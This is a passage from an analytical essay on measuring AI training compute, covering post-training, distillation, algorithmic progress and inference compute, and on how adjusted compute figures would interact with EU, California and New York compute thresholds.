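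On some tasks, post-training improves performance far more than its share of compute would suggest. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that used about 2% of the original training compute. Ruiloba Portilla cites a finding that reasoning models match ordinary models with ten times their training compute on several science and mathematics benchmarks. If post-training made up 20% of training compute and produced that entire tenfold gain, each post-training FLOP would have been equivalent to 36 pretraining FLOP on those benchmarks. That figure is too high, because part of the gain comes from the models reasoning for longer when they are used, but even a much lower one would mean that pretraining and post-training FLOP can't simply be added together.

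The exchange rate also depends on what one measures. In the experiments of Rofin and colleagues, fine-tuning on instructions always reduced general ability, so the extra compute had negative value on those tests. A report on a model with substantial post-training should therefore give the quality-adjusted compute of pretraining and the raw compute of post-training separately. Adding them is harmless when post-training is around 1% of the total, because the error in counting compute is already larger than that.

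### Distillation and synthetic data

In *distillation*, a smaller "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". The teacher may generate text for the student to train on, or provide its probabilities for every possible next token (*soft labels*), which contain more information than the text alone. Either way, the student benefits from the teacher's compute, which the student's 6ND doesn't include.

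Erben and colleagues decide what to count by asking whether a computation directly updates the final model's parameters, and whether it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. If the answer to either is yes, it counts. They assign compute as follows:

- **Teacher's training.** They leave it out if the teacher is frozen. If teacher and student improve each other during training, they count the training of both.
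- **Reusable synthetic text.** They leave out both the teacher's training and the compute spent writing the text, because another developer could use the same text for another model.
- **Soft labels.** They count the operations the teacher performs to produce them.
- **Student's training.** They count all of it, including training on synthetic text.

A hypothetical example shows how much these rules matter. A student model with 8 billion parameters trains on one trillion tokens from a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

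| What the total includes | FLOP | Multiple of the student's own training |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 4.8 × 10²² | 1 |
| Student's training and the teacher's output | 8.6 × 10²³ | 18 |
| The same, if the developer keeps one text in ten | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | 170 |
| Student's training, the teacher's output and the teacher's training | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 800 |

Under these rules, the total is 4.8 × 10²² if the teacher writes text and 8.6 × 10²³ if it provides soft labels for the same number of tokens. This 18-fold difference seems hard to justify. Like generated text, a frozen teacher's labels for a fixed text don't depend on the student's state, and a developer can store them and train another student on them. By the study's own test, they should arguably be excluded. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that attribution for distillation remains an open problem.

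There are good practical reasons to leave synthetic text out. A regulator can rarely tell which model wrote a dataset. UltraFeedback, a set of rated answers used in post-training, came from 17 models, many of which are closed and have unknown training compute. The compute used per useful text also varies with how many drafts a developer rejects. Even if all these figures were known, nobody has a reliable way to work out what share of the student model's ability came from the teacher model. According to the study, however, a recital of the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model before release, which suggests that lawmakers wanted to count it.

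No rule for counting the teacher's FLOP makes quality-adjusted compute accurate for the student. The refit treats the student as if it had trained on ordinary text, which gives it a χ of 0.74 and an adjusted figure of 3.6 × 10²² FLOP. A good teacher could make the student much better than that figure suggests. Including the teacher's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would make the figure far too high, since the student can't acquire all of the teacher's ability and one teacher may train many students. The adjusted figure can be used to compare students that had the same teacher and the same kind of text, but comparing a student with a model trained on human writing requires a measured loss or a benchmark.

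This problem will probably grow, because generating text is getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla describes a loop in which a model reasons at length, its best answers become training data, and the next model of similar size starts out more capable. His data can't show whether developers run such a loop. If they do, adjusted compute could stay flat from one model to the next while abilities rise.

### Better algorithms and data

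The reference recipe ages as well. A FLOP in 2026 buys a better model than a FLOP in 2024 because developers have found better architectures, optimisers and training text. Quality-adjusted compute ignores this by design, since it holds the recipe fixed. Effective compute, which some companies use in their safety policies, includes it. For a run that took place t years after the reference recipe, a rough conversion is:

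$$C_{\text{effective}} = C_{\text{quality}} \times g^{\,t}$$

Here g is the factor by which algorithmic progress each year cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Estimates of g vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts it at about 3, and Hao and Merrill took the same value from Epoch AI's data in May 2026. Epoch AI estimated about 6 in December 2025, with a range of 1 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has estimated 16 to 60.

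The next table shows how each value affects a comparison of runs two years apart. The last two columns show how long progress would take to offset the discounts for two models discussed earlier, Llama 3 8B (χ = 0.18) and Covenant-72B (η = 0.67).

| Estimate of yearly gain | Gain over two years | Time to offset χ = 0.18 | Time to offset η = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Ho and colleagues) | 9 | 19 months | 4 months |
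| 6 (Epoch AI), range 1 to 50 | 36, range 1 to 2,500 | 11 months | 3 months |
| 16 to 60 (MIRI) | 256 to 3,600 | 5 to 7 months | 1 to 2 months |

Even at the lowest central estimate, a two-year gap between runs affects the comparison more than either discount does. For runs that far apart, knowing g would improve the comparison much more than carefully choosing a scaling law for χ. For runs within a few months of each other, χ matters more than g if a model is heavily overtrained.

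#### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they hold different measures of performance constant. Ho and colleagues used perplexity in their study of 231 language models. Estimates based on benchmark scores can be higher because they also include gains from fine-tuning, RL and training on text written by stronger models (distillation). For comparing pretraining runs, the lower figure is closer to the one needed for the conversion. The higher figures include more of the relevant progress for comparing finished models, but adding a separate credit for RL or distillation would then count those gains twice.

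An estimate also depends on whether it follows the most capable systems or the smallest ones that reach a level someone else has already reached. Catching up is easier, partly because the developer can learn from existing models. The gain also varies with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers. Using a single g for all sizes and dates is therefore a simplification.

Trends based on benchmarks can also be unstable. Ruiloba Portilla estimated how quickly the cost of running a set of benchmarks falls for models that reach a given score, and found a median of 73-fold a year. Weighting each trend by its statistical precision raised this to about 32,000-fold, and leaving out one score level brought it down to 27-fold. These figures track prices, which also fall when hardware improves, so they aren't estimates of g. But they show how much one unusual model can change such a result.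 Here it was o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was very expensive to run.

#### A check on two real models

Covenant-72B (2026) performed about as well as Llama 2 70B (2023). Its adjusted compute was about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with about 8.3 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 2 70B. That is 2.7 times less compute for similar performance, or a gain of 1.4-fold a year. Even a g of 3 a year would predict a 27-fold gain over the three years.

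The uncertainty in η can't explain this, because the gain is only 2.0-fold to 3.8-fold across Covenant-72B's whole range of η. A more likely reason is that published estimates reflect the best training recipes, which a particular developer may not know or be able to use. Benchmark matches are also approximate, and the two models were trained on different text. Multiplying Covenant-72B's figure by 27 would have overstated it tenfold relative to Llama 2 70B, so an industry-wide g is safer for describing a trend than for ranking two models.

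Allocation could be counted twice here too. Suppose the 3.7-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues credit to Chinchilla's proportions all came between GPT-3 (2020) and Chinchilla (2022). A comparison of the two that uses χ already includes that gain, so it has to be divided out of the 9-fold improvement that a g of 3 gives over two years, which leaves only 2.4-fold for other improvements.

Anyone publishing adjusted figures for models from different years should therefore state the year of the reference recipe and report effective compute separately, with a range. In trends, growth in training compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency multiply. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold (g = 3), effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and algorithms account for about 40% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

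### Compute spent when the model is used

A finished model can do better on some tasks if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. This changes neither its parameters nor its training compute, so Erben and colleagues leave the extra compute out of the training count unless the reasoning happens during training and produces examples for the same model.

Ruiloba Portilla compared published benchmark results by training compute and tokens generated. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models with ten times less training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the others reached with 111,300. He describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 14, or just under 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both values are within the range he cites from Villalobos and Atkinson, who estimated that saving one order of magnitude of training compute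 requires one to two orders of magnitude more compute when the model is used.

Compute increases by a smaller factor than tokens, because models trained with less compute are usually smaller and so use less compute per token. If both models were compute-optimal, the one trained with a tenth of the compute would have about a third of the parameters. Fourteen times as many tokens would then take between four and five times as much compute.

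This can largely cancel the discount for overtraining. Llama 3 8B has a χ of 0.18, so it is 5.5 times less efficient than a compute-optimal model with the same training budget, which would have about 81 billion parameters. At the exchange rates above, Llama 3 8B could close this gap by generating 7 to 11 times as many tokens, each using a tenth of the compute. So on a task that rewards long reasoning, the two models might perform about equally well with the same inference compute. Llama 3 8B is not a reasoning model, so this example illustrates the size of the effect and doesn't predict the model's scores.

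The substitution has limits. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens for models from every period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. However, he averaged the scores of the best models in each group, and newer models tend to have both more training compute and better methods, so some of the apparent benefit of training compute may come from the better methods.

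Comparing two models released on the same day avoids this problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher at every level of reasoning effort. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model also gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, which tests how well models use tools in conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more per token. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that extra reasoning helps small models most on easier tasks. Some tasks may also remain unsolvable for a model no matter how much it reasons. He cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found that models below a critical size fail to learn rare, complex tasks even with unlimited data.

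Adjusted figures can therefore still be used to compare two models' training, but comparing their performance requires a stated inference budget. That budget should be given in FLOP as well as tokens, because a 70-billion-parameter model uses almost nine times as much compute per token as an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Which runs can be compared

| Pair of runs | Comparison by adjusted compute | Main caution |
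|---|---|---|
| Same recipe and text, both within ten times the best ratio | Good | Use one scaling law for both; differences below about 10% are within the counting error |
| Compute-optimal and about 100 times overtrained | Rough | χ may be 0.18 or 0.29 depending on the law; fine-tuning can cancel late gains at thousands of tokens per parameter |
| Centralised and distributed, same recipe | Rough | η may be uncertain by a factor of two or more |
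| Two models with about 1% post-training | Good for pretraining | Small amounts of fine-tuning can still change particular abilities |
| With and without a large RL phase | Pretraining only | Report RL compute separately; its value differs from task to task |
| Two students with the same teacher and the same kind of text | Fair | χ comes from a law for ordinary text |
| A student and a model trained on human text | Poor | Counting the teacher can change the total 18-fold to 800-fold |
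| Similar methods, a few months apart | Fair | Progress may offset a moderate η |
| Two years apart | Poor without effective compute | The correction may be 9-fold or over 1,000-fold, and a given developer may gain much less |
| Same training compute, different budgets for use | Good for training, poor for performance | A tenfold gap in training may take about 14 times the tokens to close, if the task allows it |

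## Using the figure to set a threshold

The AI laws of the EU, California and New York all set their compute limits in raw FLOP, with no discount for a poor balance between model size and training data or for slow communication. Applying the same limits to quality-adjusted compute would exempt some training runs that are now covered and add almost no new ones, because adjusted compute is practically never higher than raw compute.

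### What the laws count

| Rule | Limit | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ FLOP, for models that generate language, images or video | Whether a model is "general-purpose" |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Whether the law presumes "high-impact capabilities" |
| EU guidelines | One third of the original model's training compute | Whether a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties |
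| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Whether a model is a "frontier model" |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Whether a model is a "frontier model" |

A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP has to evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it, which can be before training starts. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

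The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to give companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk AI systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the changes did not suspend or delay the obligations for general-purpose models.

The 10²⁵ limit applies to *cumulative* compute, which is broader than 6ND. The Commission's guidelines count the operations used to generate synthetic training text, including rejected drafts, unless the text is publicly accessible. In the earlier distillation example, counting the teacher's output and rejected drafts raised the total to 170 times the student's 6ND. It makes sense to apply the χ discount only to the student's 6ND, not to the rest of the total.

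The final version of New York's RAISE Act dates from 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" and imposes its heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* gives the same thresholds for California's law, which has been in force since January 2026. New York also counts operations the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

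Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that an earlier version of the law also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. At an assumed price of $2 per H100 hour and 40% utilisation, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 4% of the 10²⁶ limit. The final definition uses only the operation count, so a small model distilled from a very capable one can now fall outside it.

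### Five runs under raw and adjusted limits

The table applies the EU's 10²⁵ limit to five runs, using the C4 law and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. The second is the 160-billion-parameter run from Rahman's results, treated here as centralised. The last three are hypothetical.

| Run | Raw compute (FLOP) | Adjusted, refit | Adjusted, C4 law | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes, on every count |
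| 160 billion parameters, 28.2 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes, on every count |
| 100 billion parameters, 30 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Raw yes; adjusted depends on the law |
| 300 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens, distributed with η = 0.7 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 7.4 × 10²⁴ | Raw only |
| 50 billion parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Raw only |

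Which side of the threshold the 100-billion-parameter run falls on depends on which law is used. Its two adjusted figures are about 30% apart, and both laws are defensible choices. If the 160-billion-parameter run were distributed, its side of the threshold could also depend on the order of the calculation, as in the earlier example with an η of 0.5.

None of the five runs reaches the American limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. Another of Rahman's runs, with 250 billion parameters and 166 trillion tokens, takes 2.5 × 10²⁶ raw FLOP. Under the refit, χ alone reduces this to 7.9 × 10²⁵, which is below the limit.

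#### Small models that could never reach the limit

Since model size caps adjusted compute, a model needs at least 46 billion parameters to reach 10²⁵ adjusted FLOP under the refit, or about 35 billion under the C4 law. A limit of 10²⁵ adjusted FLOP would therefore exempt every dense model below the minimum size. Both figures are extrapolations, but any law of the Chinchilla form implies some minimum.

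Adjusted compute plainly doesn't give the result the Commission wants at the lower EU limit of 10²³ FLOP. The Commission chose that limit to match the compute typically used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, and it lists seven language models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters in support. Six of the seven exceed the limit on the raw count, but none does on the adjusted count. The smallest, trained on 36 trillion tokens, falls from 1.3 × 10²³ to about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP under the refit. A regulator adopting adjusted compute would therefore have to choose new limits as well as a new formula.

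The one-third rule for modified models would also be harder to trigger if it used adjusted compute. A company that continued training Llama 3 8B would pass one third of the original compute after 5 trillion more tokens. Under the refit, those tokens raise the model's adjusted compute by only 9%. Raising it by a third would take about 29 trillion more tokens, which would use nearly twice the original training compute. But 5 trillion tokens of specialised text could considerably change what the model can do. The Commission set the rule to catch significant changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and an adjusted version would miss many of them.

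### The case for raw operations

According to Heim and Koessler, raw compute has other advantages as a first filter besides being available before training. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check it from hardware use without learning the model's design. It also rises with cost, so the burden falls mainly on developers with large budgets.

Erben and colleagues list the same advantages. They recommend setting the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing it regularly, instead of tying it to a fixed level of capability. Such a filter doesn't have to rank models exactly, as long as the limit is low enough to include the ones that deserve a closer look.

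Adjusted compute keeps only some of these advantages. A developer can calculate χ before training from the planned N and D, but often has to guess η. A cloud provider can check chip-hours, but these give only the product of N and D. An outsider who knows only that a run took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore can't calculate its adjusted compute. Under the refit, it is close to 2 × 10²⁵ if the model has 400 billion parameters, but 4.3 × 10²⁴ if it has 50 billion.

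Quality-adjusted compute also tracks the cost of training less closely than raw FLOP does. A developer who uses 10²⁵ FLOP on a badly proportioned model can evidently afford a run of that size, and may proportion the next one better. With a threshold set in raw FLOP, the regulator would learn of that developer after the first run.

Heim and Koessler also claim that developers can't easily get around a raw limit, because using less compute generally makes a model less capable. This is true if the model's design and its ratio of parameters to training tokens stay fixed, but a better ratio lets a developer use less raw compute with no loss of quality. The 50-billion-parameter run in the table has the same predicted loss as a compute-optimal model with about 180 billion parameters and 3.2 trillion tokens, which needs 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU limit. The adjusted figure is more consistent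 in this case because it is the same for both models.

Adjusted compute also covers less of training than the laws do. χ describes only pretraining. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining too, because scaling laws describe pretraining, fine-tuning usually uses around 1% as much compute, and developers fine-tune the same model many times. But the EU and New York also count later training, partly because it can add so much capability. An adjusted limit would have to leave that compute out of the total or include it without a discount.

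### The case against compute as a proxy

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed limit to work. She objects that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over any other number. Most of her other objections apply equally to adjusted compute.

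| Objection | Does adjusted compute answer it? |
|---|---|
| Small models can outperform much larger ones | Only when the larger model is undertrained |
| Better training data can replace compute | No, the reference recipe holds data quality fixed |
| Fine-tuning and longer reasoning add capability | No, χ describes pretraining alone |
| Models far below the limits already cause harm | No, a discount moves them further below |
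| Nobody can reliably predict which abilities appear at a given scale | No, it predicts loss, not particular abilities |
| Vague counting rules leave loopholes | No, it adds more inputs to dispute |
| A fixed limit goes out of date | No, the reference recipe ages as well |

Hooker's examples show how limited the first answer is. She says that a model with 8 billion parameters easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters but was trained on only 366 billion tokens. Under the refit, BLOOM's χ is about 0.66, so the discount correctly lowers its compute figure.

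She also notes that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, close to the best ratio, so its adjusted compute is nearly the same as its raw compute of 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3 8B is heavily overtrained. Falcon used about five times as much raw compute as Llama, but 29 times as much adjusted compute under the refit and about 18 times as much under the C4 law. The adjusted figure is a worse guide than raw compute to which of these models performs better, because Llama's advantage came from factors the adjustment leaves out, such as better text and training methods.

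Erben and colleagues, who support compute thresholds, concede that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. They point to models that reason for longer when answering, training on text generated by other models, and self-play, in which a system learns from its own attempts. Frequent updates also make it harder to say when a modified model has become a new one. Ruiloba Portilla's more recent analysis of inference scaling, discussed earlier, supports the concern about longer reasoning. None of these concerns involves the split between N and D or communication between machines.

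The dispute is partly about what a threshold is for. Heim and Koessler reply to Hooker that compute should only trigger scrutiny, and that the safeguards a model needs should depend on test results. Llama 3 8B and Falcon 180B are both below 10²⁵ FLOP, so a filter at that level would treat them the same even if compute is a poor way to rank them. A stronger objection to a filter would be a model that is among the world's most capable but was trained with less compute than the limit. Better algorithms make such a model more likely each year, and adjusted compute can't detect it.

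Hooker proposes a limit that moves automatically with the distribution of models released each year, along with a risk index combining several measures. Adjusted compute could be one of those measures. It would help distinguish a large but badly proportioned run from a large and efficient one, and benchmark results would cover some of what it misses.

### Incentives under an adjusted limit

Under an adjusted limit, a low χ or η could exempt a model, so its developer would benefit from evidence that training was inefficient. A raw limit creates no such incentive. η is easier to understate than χ because poor tuning of the distributed run also lowers it. A regulator would therefore need to see how the developer tuned both that run and the centralised run used for comparison. Without a suitable comparison, the safe default is an η of 1.

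Developers probably have little financial incentive to waste compute on purpose, since compute is expensive, but they have more incentive to describe an ordinary run as wasteful, because doing so costs very little.

An adjusted limit treats the 50-billion-parameter model and its 180-billion-parameter equivalent alike, because they have the same predicted loss. But the smaller model uses less than a third of the compute per token, so its developer can serve over three times as many tokens with the same compute. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes a model's reach as well as its capabilities. If two models are equally good, the one that needs less compute to run may therefore deserve more attention, yet it gets the larger discount.

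If developers could pick any published scaling law, some would pick the one that lowers their figure most. Under the FineWeb law, the figure for Llama 3.1 405B drops from 3.8 × 10²⁵ raw FLOP to about 1.1 × 10²⁵. A further 10% discount for communication would put an otherwise identical distributed run below the EU limit. This law would satisfy a rule that required only a good statistical fit, even though it fails at that scale.

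χ alone can exceed the 30% margin that the Commission allows for raw counts: for Llama 3 8B, the value under the C4 law is about 60% higher than under the refit. A developer could report either in good faith.

Many developers don't publish N and D, so outsiders can't check χ for their models. Regulators are better placed to check it, because the Commission strongly advises developers who contest a classification to supply the number of parameters and training examples, and EU procedure protects business secrets. The public would still have to trust the figure without seeing its inputs.

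### Effective compute as a trigger for safety tests

Two AI companies have used effective compute, a broader measure than quality-adjusted compute, in their safety policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, from the same year, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Hooker includes both policies among the frameworks that treat scale as a key to estimating risk.

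Quality-adjusted compute is better suited to deciding when a company should test a new model than to setting a threshold in law. The company compares the new model with its own previous one, and it already has N, D and a scaling law fitted to its own training runs. Nobody outside the company has to agree on the constants. Errors that affect both models largely cancel, and because the trigger is a doubling or quadrupling, even a 30% error would usually only make a test happen earlier or later.

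Quality-adjusted compute would be a poor substitute for effective compute even here. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, effective compute grows fourfold in about 15 months with no increase in raw compute. The quality-adjusted figure would not change, so a company that relied on it alone would not schedule the test.

Anthropic's calendar rule also shows that the company didn't expect effective compute to capture every improvement. The 2024 version of its policy kept a fourfold trigger and also called for a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Both companies used compute only to decide when to test, and chose safeguards based on the test results.

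### Four designs for a threshold

#### A raw limit with no further test

California and New York define a frontier model this way. A developer can work out where it stands relative to the threshold with one multiplication, and two developers with the same count get the same answer. The drawback is that the 50-billion-parameter run is covered while a compute-optimal model of equal predicted quality, with a third of the raw compute, is not. For duties such as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents, some unnecessary coverage seems acceptable. For more burdensome duties, a developer has a stronger case for having its coverage reviewed.

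#### A raw limit with adjusted compute as evidence

The EU already allows a developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to argue that the model is exceptional and doesn't present systemic risks. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and mentions scaling analyses as a basis for the forecasts. A developer could include an adjusted figure in such an analysis, along with its N, D and scaling law.

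The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Its obligations continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission may still designate the model later. These conditions reduce the harm from a badly chosen scaling law, since an analyst at the Commission can recalculate the figure with a different law.

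The adjusted figure is practically never above raw compute, so this design catches every model that an adjusted limit at the same number would catch. Only the few developers who contest need to do the hard calculations.

Adjusted compute doesn't answer the legal question of whether a model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the *most advanced models*. The Commission expects that standard to move over time. A model whose training run is equivalent to 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of optimal training could still be at the frontier, especially after reinforcement learning or distillation. The figure is most useful before training, when there is no model to test. Afterwards, benchmark results are better evidence.

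#### An adjusted limit with official constants

A regulator could publish one scaling law, one definition of N and a table of values for η. Developers could then no longer choose the most favourable scaling law, and models with equal predicted loss would get equal counts. In the EU, the Commission can already adjust the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts.

But official constants would make the results consistent without making them more accurate. The 100-billion-parameter run would be exempt under the refit but covered under the C4 law. Small changes to an exponent would have legal consequences that few people could follow, and every affected company would have a reason to lobby over them. Mixture-of-experts models would need different constants, and repeated text would need an extra term. No published experiment supports official values of η for large runs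 with many replicas.

Standard-setting is also slow. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament keeps up to date. Constants fitted to today's training methods could be obsolete before anyone agreed on them.

#### Compute first, capability tests second

Heim and Koessler favour this design. A raw compute limit identifies models early and with little effort, and tests of the finished models then determine what safeguards they need. Unlike a count of operations, the tests can detect gains from reinforcement learning, distillation, better data and longer reasoning. A badly proportioned model that scores poorly can face lighter requirements without a debate about χ.

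Tests require a finished or nearly finished model, and a developer may not bring out everything the model can do. The Commission also warns that external evaluators are still developing their methods and may initially be inconsistent. A model that stays below the compute filter may never be tested, so the EU's power to designate such models matters.

The second and fourth designs work well together. A raw limit triggers notification, an adjusted figure can support a developer's forecast before training, and test results replace the forecast once the model exists, so they can correct it if it was wrong. An adjusted limit alone lacks this correction, because a model it wrongly exempts may never be tested. Until independent groups can agree on χ for the same run to within the Commission's 30% margin, and on η to within a similar margin, the adjusted figure is better used as evidence than as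 a legal limit.
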